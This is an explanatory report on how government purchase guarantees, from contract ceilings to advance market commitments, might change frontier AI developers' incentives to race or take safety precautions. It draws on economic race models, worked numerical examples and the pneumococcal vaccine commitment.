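# Government purchase guarantees and the safety incentives of frontier AI developers

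## What a demand guarantee is and why it might affect safety

A demand guarantee is a buyer's binding promise to purchase a minimum amount of a product, or to pay a minimum price for it, made before the supplier has delivered or even invented it. Governments and charitable donors have given such promises to makers of vaccines, missiles and rare-earth magnets, mostly because the ordinary market looked too small or too uncertain to justify building a factory. A government could do the same for frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It could also attach safety conditions, which are contract terms that make payment or eligibility depend on a developer's safety performance or practice. Whether such a deal would make developers more careful or only faster is an open question, and much of the answer depends on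 what the government promises and how easily it can back out.

### Six instruments, from loose to firm

A contract ceiling hardly binds the buyer at all. It is the most a government may spend under a contract, and the government need not spend it. In July 2026 the US Army raised the ceiling on Lockheed Martin's contract for Patriot interceptor missiles to $58.6 billion. According to the Army's own notice, *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action* by Ames (2026), the obligated amount for that award, meaning the money the government had legally committed, was zero. The Army hopes the figure will act as a "demand signal" on which suppliers hire and build. Perhaps it will, but under a bare ceiling the supplier carries both the risk that orders never come and the risk that the technology fails. (The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers, worth "up to" $200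 million each, also state a maximum.)

A guaranteed minimum order is a slightly stronger commitment. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*, part of the US government's purchasing rulebook, the minimum must be more than nominal but should not exceed what the government is "fairly certain to order". The minimum can still be low. Wifcon's *FAR 16.504 (a): Indefinite quantity contracts* collects rulings under which there is no "magic number" for the minimum, one of which concerns a company's complaint about a guaranteed minimum of $2,500. The buyer bears the demand risk up to the minimum, while the supplier bears the demand risk beyond it and all the risk of failing to deliver.

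Long-term purchase agreements go further. The Pentagon uses multiyear procurement, in which a single contract covers two to five years of output. Most estimates of the savings fall between 5 and 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025), because a contractor that trusts the orders will train workers and modernise its plant. A cancellation penalty gives the contractor some reason to trust them. The buyer therefore takes on most of the demand risk for the term, while the supplier, working at a fixed price, keeps the technical risk. The law also requires a stable design, which a program usually shows by having already built and tested a few of the items. A frontier developer would struggle to meet that requirement because its product changes several times a year.

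With a price floor, the buyer protects the supplier against a fall in the market price. In 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, the operator of the only significant US rare-earth mine, at least $110 per kilogram for a metal oxide used in magnets. The price inside China was then under $60, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*. The floor runs for ten years and covers material "stockpiled or sold", in the company's words, quoted in Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*. The company therefore has to produce the material but doesn't have to find a customer for it.

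An advance market commitment (AMC) is a demand guarantee open to any supplier whose product meets a published specification. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the basic design, which donors first tried with $1.5 billion for a pneumococcal vaccine. Donors put a fund in escrow, so they cannot use the money for anything else. The supplier collects a fixed subsidy for each dose a poor country buys, until the fund runs out. The supplier bears all the risk that its research fails. It also bears some of the risk that demand is low, because the country must choose to buy and pay a small amount itself. Kremer and colleagues call this payment a "kill switch" because it stops donors from paying for a product that meets the letter of the specification but is of little use.

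Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays for the work whether or not the work succeeds, up to an agreed cost. It therefore bears most of the technical risk, and demand hardly comes into it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026) reserves the form for work that an agency cannot define or cost well enough to fix a price, and concedes that the variety with a fixed fee gives contractors "only a minimum incentive to control costs". For safety that weakness has an attractive side, since a developer that can bill the government for its precautions has little reason to skimp on them. But the same rules forbid cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. Buying AI as ordinary commercial software is the most common federal route, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government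 contracts?*

### The hold-up problem

Economists mostly justify guarantees by the hold-up problem, in which a supplier underinvests because it expects the buyer to force the price down once the investment is made. Suppose a developer must spend $600 million to build a system that only the government wants, and $100 million to run it. The system is worth $1 billion to the government. The project should go ahead, since it leaves $300 million for the two sides to share.

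Once the developer has spent the $600 million, however, that money no longer affects the bargaining. The two sides divide the $1 billion of value less the $100 million of running costs. If they have equal bargaining power, each takes $450 million, so the price is $550 million and the developer loses $150 million overall. The developer foresees this loss and never builds. If, before construction starts, the government makes a binding promise to pay $800 million, the developer builds and earns $100 million, and the government gains $200 million.

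Kremer and colleagues express the same point as a formula. Let *D*(*p*) be the quantity the donor would want at price *p*, *c* the cost of producing a unit, and *κ* the cost of the capacity to produce it. If the supplier and donor decided together, they would build capacity *D*(*c* + *κ*). A supplier that decides alone and captures a share *β* of the gains from bargaining builds only *D*(*c* + *κ*/*β*), which is smaller because demand falls as price rises. It treats each dollar of capacity as if it cost 1/*β* dollars, or two dollars when the two sides have equal bargaining power. As *β* falls towards zero, the supplier builds nothing.

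Hold-up describes the market for general-purpose AI models rather poorly, because developers can sell the same model to many other customers if a government bargains too hard. It is more plausible for investments that commercial customers do not pay for, such as a data center hardened against foreign spies or several extra months of testing before a release. If so, the economic case for a guarantee is stronger when the government is buying extra security and testing than when it is buying more capable models.

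Care is hard to specify in a contract. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that a vague target brings back the hold-up problem. The funder can avoid paying by declaring that the supplier fell short, and a court will have trouble ruling otherwise. The supplier knows this, so it invests less. A promise to reward "safe AI" would have the same problem.

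### Pull and push funding

Guarantees are a form of pull funding. Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* defines pull funding as paying for outputs and outcomes, and push funding, such as a research grant, as paying for inputs. Center for Global Development's *Can Pull Financing Support Both Climate and Development Goals?* compares pull funding to firing the starting gun on a race, and push funding to investing in one horse. The comparison is a little uncomfortable for AI because many people fear an AI race.

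Pull funding works best when the remaining task is to produce more of something that already works. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol, a mature technology, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, which guaranteed demand did not produce, and output fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut the required volumes.

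Clancy and colleagues also use AI safety as their example of a problem that a government can name without being able to specify the solution. The government may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to describe a verifiably safe system or a test for one. Where the funder can still identify capable teams, Clancy and colleagues favor research contracts, joint ventures and actively managed research programs, most of which are push funding. An AMC for "a safe model" would fail because the government could not specify what qualifies. A purchase guarantee could still set narrower conditions on the developer's practices, such as completing a named set of tests or admitting an independent assessor, a body other than the buyer and seller that decides whether the supplier has met the specification.

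Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* observes that the commercial market is the most familiar form of pull funding. That market already gives frontier developers strong incentives. A government guarantee would add to them, and a small one might change safety very little, for better or worse.

### Why a government's promise is less firm than a company's

If a private company breaks a contract, it usually has to put the other side where it would have been had the deal gone through. *Public-private Partnerships and Termination for Convenience Clauses* explains that this includes the present value of the profits the other side expected. The US government, however, can end nearly all its contracts without any fault by the supplier, under a right called termination for convenience. Courts have recognised this right even where the contract does not mention it, in a line of cases that goes back to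 naval equipment left over from the Civil War. The supplier recovers its costs and some profit on the work it has done. It generally cannot recover the profit it expected on the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*.

If the government canceled the $800 million promise after the developer had spent half of its $700 million in costs, it would owe roughly $400 million. A private buyer would owe about $450 million, which is the $350 million spent plus the full $100 million of expected profit. The gap grows with the length of the contract, because most of the profit in a long contract comes in the later years, which a guarantee is supposed to secure.

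Only the government has this right, and agencies use it. They terminated nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A supplier can sue, but it must prove bad faith by clear and convincing evidence.

Cancellation penalties should make a purchase guarantee more credible, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as a disincentive to cancelling. An earlier GAO review of weapons programs casts some doubt on how much they deter, because termination costs were generally not a major factor in the Pentagon's decisions to end programs. Those decisions followed changed military needs and tight budgets. A frontier developer should probably assume that a penalty would not stop the government from cancelling an AI contract if its priorities changed.

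Yearly budgets weaken the promise further. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from signing contracts before Congress has appropriated the money. Congress can authorise a contract over several years, but the government typically commits firmly to one year and makes the rest depend on future appropriations. If Congress then withholds the money, the Pentagon has to renegotiate, suspend or terminate the contract. The Department of War's *DoW Secures 7-Year Agreements With General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin* announces guaranteed minimum yearly quantities of missile parts, but with funding "subject to annual appropriations". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon and Lockheed presented their seven-year missile plan in January 2026, there was confidence of agreement "conceptually" but no assurance that Congress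 would pay.

A government can make its commitment more binding by putting the money in escrow, where it can't be spent on other things. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, a basic advance market commitment gives the supplier no incentive to invest if the donor can divert the fund. US agencies rarely go as far as escrow. Kosiak and Bonnifield, in a 2021 paper for the Center for Global Development, partly blame regulatory and legal barriers for the US government's limited use of pull funding.

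### Three things called safety

People who argue about AI contracts use "safety" to mean at least three things, and a purchase guarantee bears on each differently.

One is the reliability of the product, meaning whether the model gives correct answers and keeps working under strain. Failures hurt the buyer directly, and the buyer can test for reliability, so it has good reason to put reliability in the specification, as procurement officers have long done with trucks and radios.

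Another is limits on use. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes because it wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such limits restrain the buyer, so the buyer is unlikely to pay extra for them, and a developer that depends on the buyer's money may find it harder to insist on them.

Another kind of safety comes from the developer's own precautions against severe harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or withholding it if the test results are bad. These precautions are the hardest kind of safety to buy, because most of the people who would be hurt are neither buyer nor seller, and a government agency cannot tell from using a model whether the developer took them. They also matter most in the debate over guarantees. A contract that pays well for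 reliability could even draw staff and computing power away from them.

### Two opposed expectations

A guarantee might improve safety by reducing a developer's fear of falling behind. Precautions have an opportunity cost, the output or time a firm gives up to take them, and this matters more to a firm that may lose its next customer to a faster rival. If the money will still be there in six months, the developer can spend those months testing. Defense contractors with secure orders invest in workers and plant that they would not risk on yearly contracts, and a developer might treat security staff and evaluation teams in the same way. The guarantee also gives the government leverage, because a large customer can make safety a condition of payment, while a government with no contract can only ask or legislate. Even termination for convenience helps a little, because it lets the government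 drop a careless developer without proving a breach.

On the pessimistic view, a guarantee raises the reward for winning and so encourages racing, which means cutting precautions to reach a capability or a contract before rivals. An AMC with a fixed fund, for example, pays a subsidy until the fund runs out, so the first supplier to arrive can collect most of the money and a more careful one that arrives later may get nothing. Developers can also borrow against guaranteed revenue. The MP Materials deal came with $1 billion of commercial debt from JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and a frontier developer would very likely spend such money on computing power. The buyer's leverage over safety also lasts only while it can do without the supplier. An agency that has built its operations around one company's model will hesitate to cut that company off over a missed safety test.

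These views conflict less than they seem to, because they tend to be about different contracts. The hopeful view fits a contract that promises steady revenue, under conditions an outsider can check, to a developer that keeps its share even if a rival ships first. The pessimistic view fits a large open prize for the first model to reach some level of ability. Most real contracts fall between these two, and determining whether they help or harm safety takes evidence as well as argument.

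No study has measured how purchase guarantees affect the safety of frontier AI developers. Large government agreements with these developers date only from 2025, there are few such developers, and outsiders can't see many of their precautions. Severe harms may also be too rare to yield useful statistics. For now, researchers have to rely on evidence about investment, quality and accidents from vaccine makers, weapons contractors and other industries with a longer record of guaranteed demand. That evidence is better on reliability, which buyers and regulators have long measured, than on precautions against harms that have not yet happened.

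## What economic models predict about guarantees, racing and care

Economists and philosophers have built several models of developers racing to build powerful AI. None includes a purchase guarantee, but most include something a guarantee would change, such as how much better it is to finish first than second, or how much a developer would lose in a disaster. A government can't use the models to estimate how large the effects would be, because nobody has measured most of their inputs. They are more useful for working out which terms of a guarantee would encourage racing and which would discourage it.

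### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* enmity, but it can equally represent money, since a team minds losing more when the winner takes most of the revenue.

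Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, because the prize exists only if the AI works. The benefit of the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*. On the other side, the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and it now has an extra chance *ε* of turning that win into a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, at

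*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity, *e*, cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. A government can't do much about *μ*, which depends on the technology, but it can change *e* with money and the number of teams, *n*, by attracting or discouraging suppliers.

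The race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A government that published the capability scores of everyone bidding for a guarantee might therefore do some harm. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that information about whether a rival has stopped helps. In its model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and each would stop at a dangerous point if it could see that its rival had stopped too. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may continue until disaster occurs. Sharing evidence that a rival has paused therefore seems safer than sharing evidence of how close behind it is.

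Limited experimental evidence supports the idea that the fear of losing drives people to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices, but the data did not support the hypothesised effect of the level of risk. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the result suggests paying attention to how a guarantee treats the developer in second place.

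### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two developers compete for a market, and each can be careful or hasty. Winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A hasty developer beats a careful one 80 percent of the time, and two developers of the same type each win half the time. Haste costs a developer 10 in expected accident losses.

Haste raises a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, from 50 to 80 percent against a careful rival and from 20 to 50 percent against a hasty one. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain from haste is 0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14 whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore choose haste, and each expects to earn 50 instead of the 60 each would expect if both were careful.

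Now the government adds a guarantee of 50.

| Who receives the 50 | Gap between winning and losing | Gain from haste |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 14 |
| The winner | 130 | 29 |
| Both developers | 80 | 14 |
| The runner-up | 30 | −1 |

In general, let *d* be the increase in the chance of winning that haste brings, *W* and *L* the total payoffs of the winner and the loser, and *a* the expected accident losses. The gain from haste is then

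*d*(*W* − *L*) − *a*.

In this formula, a guarantee affects the gain from haste only if it changes the payoff gap *W* − *L*. A guarantee of 500 to each developer would cost the government 1,000 and leave the gain from haste at 14. A rule that took 24 from the winner and gave it to the loser would cost the government nothing and narrow the gap to 32, at which point developers would no longer gain from haste.

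Paying the runner-up sounds perverse, and a government would have trouble defending it. The payment also has a limit, because above 80 a developer would rather lose than win. Splitting an order between the developers is more realistic. If the government would otherwise have given the whole 50 to the winner, giving 25 to each developer lowers the gain from haste from 29 to 14. That only returns the incentive to its level before the government started buying.

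### Paying for a passed safety test

Suppose instead that the government pays 50 to any developer that passes a safety test, whether or not it wins the market. Let *r* be the chance that a careful developer gets the money, and *q* the chance that a hasty developer doesn't. Care then earns 50*r* from the guarantee and haste earns 50(1 − *q*), so the gain from haste becomes

14 − 50(*r* + *q* − 1).

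Developers no longer gain from haste once *r* + *q* exceeds 1.28. A test that passes 90 percent of careful developers (*r* = 0.9) and refuses half of the hasty ones (*q* = 0.5) turns the gain of 14 from haste into a loss of 6. If the same test refuses only 30 percent of the hasty ones, haste still gains 4. A test that everybody passes is no better than paying both developers unconditionally, and a test that nobody can pass doesn't reduce the gain from haste either.

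The size of the guarantee does matter here, because a larger payment widens the gap between what a developer earns by passing and by failing. For a guarantee of *G*, *r* + *q* must exceed 1 + 14/*G*. If the guarantee is 140, this threshold is 1.1, so a fairly crude test is enough. If the guarantee is 14 or less, even a perfect test does not make care profitable. A small contract with demanding safety conditions may therefore fail to encourage care, even if the government enforces all of them.

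A safety condition also works better when every developer that meets it gets paid, not just the winner. Suppose the 50 goes only to the winner, and only if it passes a perfect test. A developer then loses 11 by being hasty if its rival is careful, but still gains 4 if its rival is hasty, because a careful developer would beat a hasty one only one time in five and so would seldom collect the guarantee. If both developers are careful, or both are hasty, neither gains by switching alone. The hasty outcome looks more likely, since developers already gain from haste before the guarantee is introduced.

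All of this assumes that somebody runs a good test. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how to pay the testers. In its model, governments require AI companies to hire private regulators as independent assessors. A regulator can pay 1 unit for good detection methods, which catch unsafe companies 60 percent of the time, or pay nothing and catch nobody. Companies see what the regulator chose before they decide how safe to be.

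Paying regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave well whenever a good regulator is watching. The good regulator then has nobody to catch and loses its investment of 1, while a lazy regulator breaks even. Regulators learn to be lazy, and companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues prefer what they call vigilant incentives, under which the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The good regulator then earns 0.2 and the lazy one earns nothing. More generally, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well.

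The scheme rewards assessors, not developers, so it doesn't replace the safety condition in a purchase guarantee, but it would help keep *q* high. If assessors refused 60 percent of hasty developers, the guarantee in the example would work as long as they passed more than 68 percent of careful ones. Bova and colleagues add that companies would probably pay more to assessors they expect to be lenient, which is a reason for the government to pay them instead. The government would also need its own staff who can find what assessors miss. When the risk is low and speed is valuable, overly aggressive detection in the model can slow down companies that society would have preferred to let move quickly.

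### When a developer has something to lose

The worked example fixes accident losses at 10, so an equal guarantee to both developers has no effect. But if a serious accident would also end the contract, a guaranteed income gives a developer more to lose. In the formula, the accident acts as a safety test that every careful developer passes, so *r* = 1 and *q* is the extra chance of such an accident due to haste. If haste adds 10 percentage points to that chance, a guarantee of 50 to both developers lowers the gain from haste from 14 to 9. A guarantee of 140 would lower it to zero.

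Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a disaster ends all profits and a firm keeps advancing as long as the proportional increase in its profit exceeds the added risk. If a company earns 10 a year and its next AI model would raise that to 11, it will accept almost a 10 percent chance of disaster. A flat guarantee of another 10 a year, which is not in their model, would raise those figures to 20 and 21, and the company would accept only about a 5 percent chance. In one of their examples, firms in a larger market stop earlier because they already earn large margins and have proportionally less to gain from further progress. The guarantee's effect depends on it being flat, because a contract that pays more for a more capable AI model would restore much of the incentive to keep advancing.

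Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race among three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by more than

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate (unrelated to the *r* in the safety test). The term *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the part of the labs' combined stakes that only the winner gets. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If the labs agreed on a common speed, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

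A guarantee could move *π* in either direction. Gan starts from *π* = 0.5, at which the labs devote half their computing power to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. At *π* = 0.25 they devote 8 percent and the chance falls to 49 percent. At *π* = 0.75 they devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent. The prize initially equals the labs' secure value, which is what each lab keeps if it loses, so tripling every lab's secure value would lower *π* to 0.25, and tripling the prize would raise it to 0.75. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements are also far too small to triple the value of a frontier developer.

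Safety conditions can be less effective if they don't also limit speed. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent makes the labs race harder, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord lowers risk somewhat but doesn't slow the race. This suggests that a purchase contract may reduce risk more by requiring a minimum testing period before release than by requiring a minimum safety budget.

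### Cheaper computing power and the safety tax

Whether the extra computing power that a guarantee can finance makes models safer depends on what researchers call the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study it by changing the price of computing power. Their developers divide the computing power they buy between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

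*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts spent on performance and safety, and *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance respond to more computing power. *θ* is the safety tax, and when it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

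If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* = *β* = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19 percent if the safety tax *θ* is 0.5 and worsen by about 16 percent if it is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical developers compete. Cheaper computing power reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and increases it if *θ* is smaller. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for frontier models, so we can't tell from this economic model whether extra money helps in general. Jensen and colleagues reached their findings by solving the model numerically at many test points, and don't offer them as mathematical proofs.

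A moderate subsidy to a single developer may reduce safety by intensifying the contest. A very large one brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend freely on precautions. Using this result to justify an enormous guarantee for one trusted company requires two assumptions. The first is that the winner's reward is fixed, so the company has no reason to go faster once it is safely ahead. The second is that the subsidy is large enough to make the other developers give up, but frontier developers with commercial customers are unlikely to quit just because they lost a government order.

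Subsidizing the more responsible company can still lower safety. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the worried developer is better than subsidizing the other. When the difference is modest, the same subsidy often lowers safety. For developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, one reason Jensen and colleagues give is that the less cautious developer takes less care in order to keep up.

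Subsidizing the weaker developer can also backfire. When the safety tax is high, money that helps it catch up makes the race closer and gives both developers more reason to skimp on safety. The runner-up payment in the worked example avoids this by making defeat less painful without making the runner-up faster. In practice, a developer could borrow against the promised payment and spend the money on catching up. A government that wanted only to reduce the incentive to skimp would have to pay after the race or restrict how the developer used the money.

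### Safety that customers pay for

Most failures of AI systems are much smaller than the disasters in the race models. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies how much companies will spend to prevent these smaller failures. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays the fine. Both the provider and the agencies can make such failures rarer by collecting more data for safety training. An agency's own data suit its needs better, but the provider's data help every agency.

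The provider has a reason to spend money on safety because it can charge more for a safer model. However, it faces the hold-up problem because it negotiates its fees after spending the money. Suppose the provider captures half the gains from bargaining, charges a flat fee, and has safety data that lose value when agencies apply them to their own tasks (at a rate of *ρ* = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). As long as the agencies still collect some data themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. A government could remove the hold-up problem by fixing the fee in advance, but if the fee didn't depend on safety, the provider would have no reason to spend anything on it.

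In this economic model, a larger market never lowers total safety spending and often raises it, but the extra spending may come entirely from the agencies. While the agencies collect their own data, the provider's work mainly saves them some of that effort, and the saving depends on the cost of data, not on how many customers the agencies serve. The provider's spending grows with the market only once it already does so much that the agencies collect no data themselves. Adding more firms that use the AI model has a stronger effect, because the same data then benefit more buyers. A guarantee that brought many separate agencies to one AI model might therefore do more for its safety than one that increased a single agency's use of it.

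The provider spends at least as much on safety when it charges subscription fees as when it charges per token, the small unit of text by which providers usually bill. This is mildly encouraging for guarantees, because a promised yearly payment resembles a subscription.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and focuses on errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The firms harmed by these errors are also the provider's customers, so they can reward it for preventing them. The results therefore apply to reliability but offer little evidence about precautions against severe harm. Tsoy also leaves out the opportunity cost of safety in a boom, which is central to economists' models of mine accidents.

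### What the worked example leaves out

The example has two developers, while an AMC or another generous guarantee may attract more. A payment to runners-up would also give companies a reason to enter the race without trying to win. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so when two teams become three, enmity has to fall by a third to keep safety the same. In Gan's model, labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. However, extra teams can lower the risk in the race model if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Still, a government that wants to pay everyone who passes a safety test should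 probably limit who may take part.

Extra capital can speed up the whole field without changing anyone's chance of winning. If both developers borrow against their guarantees and buy the same amount of computing power, the gain from haste in the example stays at 14, but powerful systems arrive sooner and safety researchers have less time. Extra capacity is the whole purpose of the guarantee in the vaccine model of Kremer and colleagues, but in AI that capacity is computing power, which a developer can also use to train its next model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of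 disaster, given that some firm develops AGI, depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

Spending some of the new money on safety research would help, though it might not end the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Even when safety knowledge improves almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology, both still race at full speed under some conditions.

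Foreign rivals are also missing. A government can set conditions for companies that want its money, but a foreign developer may not want the contract. Gan doesn't model foreign competition, but does calculate what happens when one of three labs slows almost to a stop on its own. The other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal players, which it describes as consistent with the rivalry between the United States and China. A government that sees the race this way will be reluctant to refuse payment to its own leading developer, which in the example would lower *q* when the test mattered most.

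Finally, the example counts only the hasty developer's own expected loss of 10. The developer would make the same choice whether outsiders' expected losses were 10 or 10,000. If it had to bear more of the harm, haste would stop being the better choice once its own expected losses exceeded 24, even without a guarantee. A purchase contract could shift some of the harm to the developer by making it repay the government after a serious accident. But a company can't repay more than it owns, and the accidents that worry people most could cost far more than that.

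## Evaluations of purchase commitments for vaccines

Vaccine donors have already promised money in advance and attached a safety standard to it, which is much of what a government might try with AI. The best-studied case is the $1.5 billion advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccine. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries when donors pledged the money in 2007. A vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the donors needed manufacturing capacity more than a new invention.

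### How the commitment worked

Italy and the United Kingdom gave almost three quarters of the money, and Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation gave the rest. The World Bank held the funds, UNICEF signed the supply contracts, and Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the program.

A manufacturer that wanted a share of the fund had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer's share of the fund matched its share of that target. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It receives the money as an extra $3.50 a dose on about a fifth of the 500 million doses it has promised. It therefore receives up to $7 for each early dose, which helps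 to pay for the factory, and at most $3.50 for each later one.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled it to $225 million, and both promised more in later rounds. By the end of 2020 the fund had paid $1.31 billion and UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), an outside team's final evaluation of the program.

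The commitment protected the manufacturers' price better than their sales. They collected the subsidy only on doses that countries ordered, and Pfizer received more than GSK because demand for its vaccine was higher. The evaluation found that the official demand forecasts were consistently too optimistic about volume and timing. Manufacturers paid to store unsold doses and lost confidence in the forecasts. A frontier AI developer would face a similar risk if its contract guaranteed a price per user but not a number of users, because agencies might adopt its models slowly.

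### Why a plain subsidy adds no capacity

The original plan was the basic advance market commitment (AMC) design, which paid a fixed subsidy per dose regardless of how much capacity a manufacturer promised. Kremer and colleagues, who sat on the expert group that advised on the terms, prove that this design can fail to increase a manufacturer's incentive to build capacity.

Suppose a single manufacturer can draw on a $1.5 billion fund that pays $3.50 a dose, enough for about 430 million doses. If its factory makes 100 million doses a year, it empties the fund in a little over four years. If it builds a factory half that size, it takes more than eight years but still collects the full amount. As long as the unspent money stays in the fund and earns interest at the market rate, the delay costs the manufacturer nothing, so a bigger factory doesn't increase the value of the subsidy.

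Let *V*(*Q*) be the profit the manufacturer would expect from a factory of capacity *Q* without any subsidy, *F* the size of the fund, and *β* the manufacturer's share of the gains from bargaining. With the plain subsidy, its profit is

*V*(*Q*) + *βF*.

The second term doesn't depend on *Q*, so the manufacturer chooses the same capacity as before. Now suppose it can collect only a fraction of the fund, equal to its output divided by a target *T*. Up to that target, its profit becomes

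*V*(*Q*) + *βFQ*/*T*,

and each extra unit of capacity is worth an additional *βF*/*T*. The expert group recommended this version and the donors adopted it. In the actual program, each extra dose of promised yearly output entitled a manufacturer to another $7.50 from the fund.

The result also holds for any number of competing manufacturers, as long as they would have used all their capacity without the subsidy. A plain subsidy works somewhat better if the unspent money loses value over time, because delay then costs a manufacturer money.

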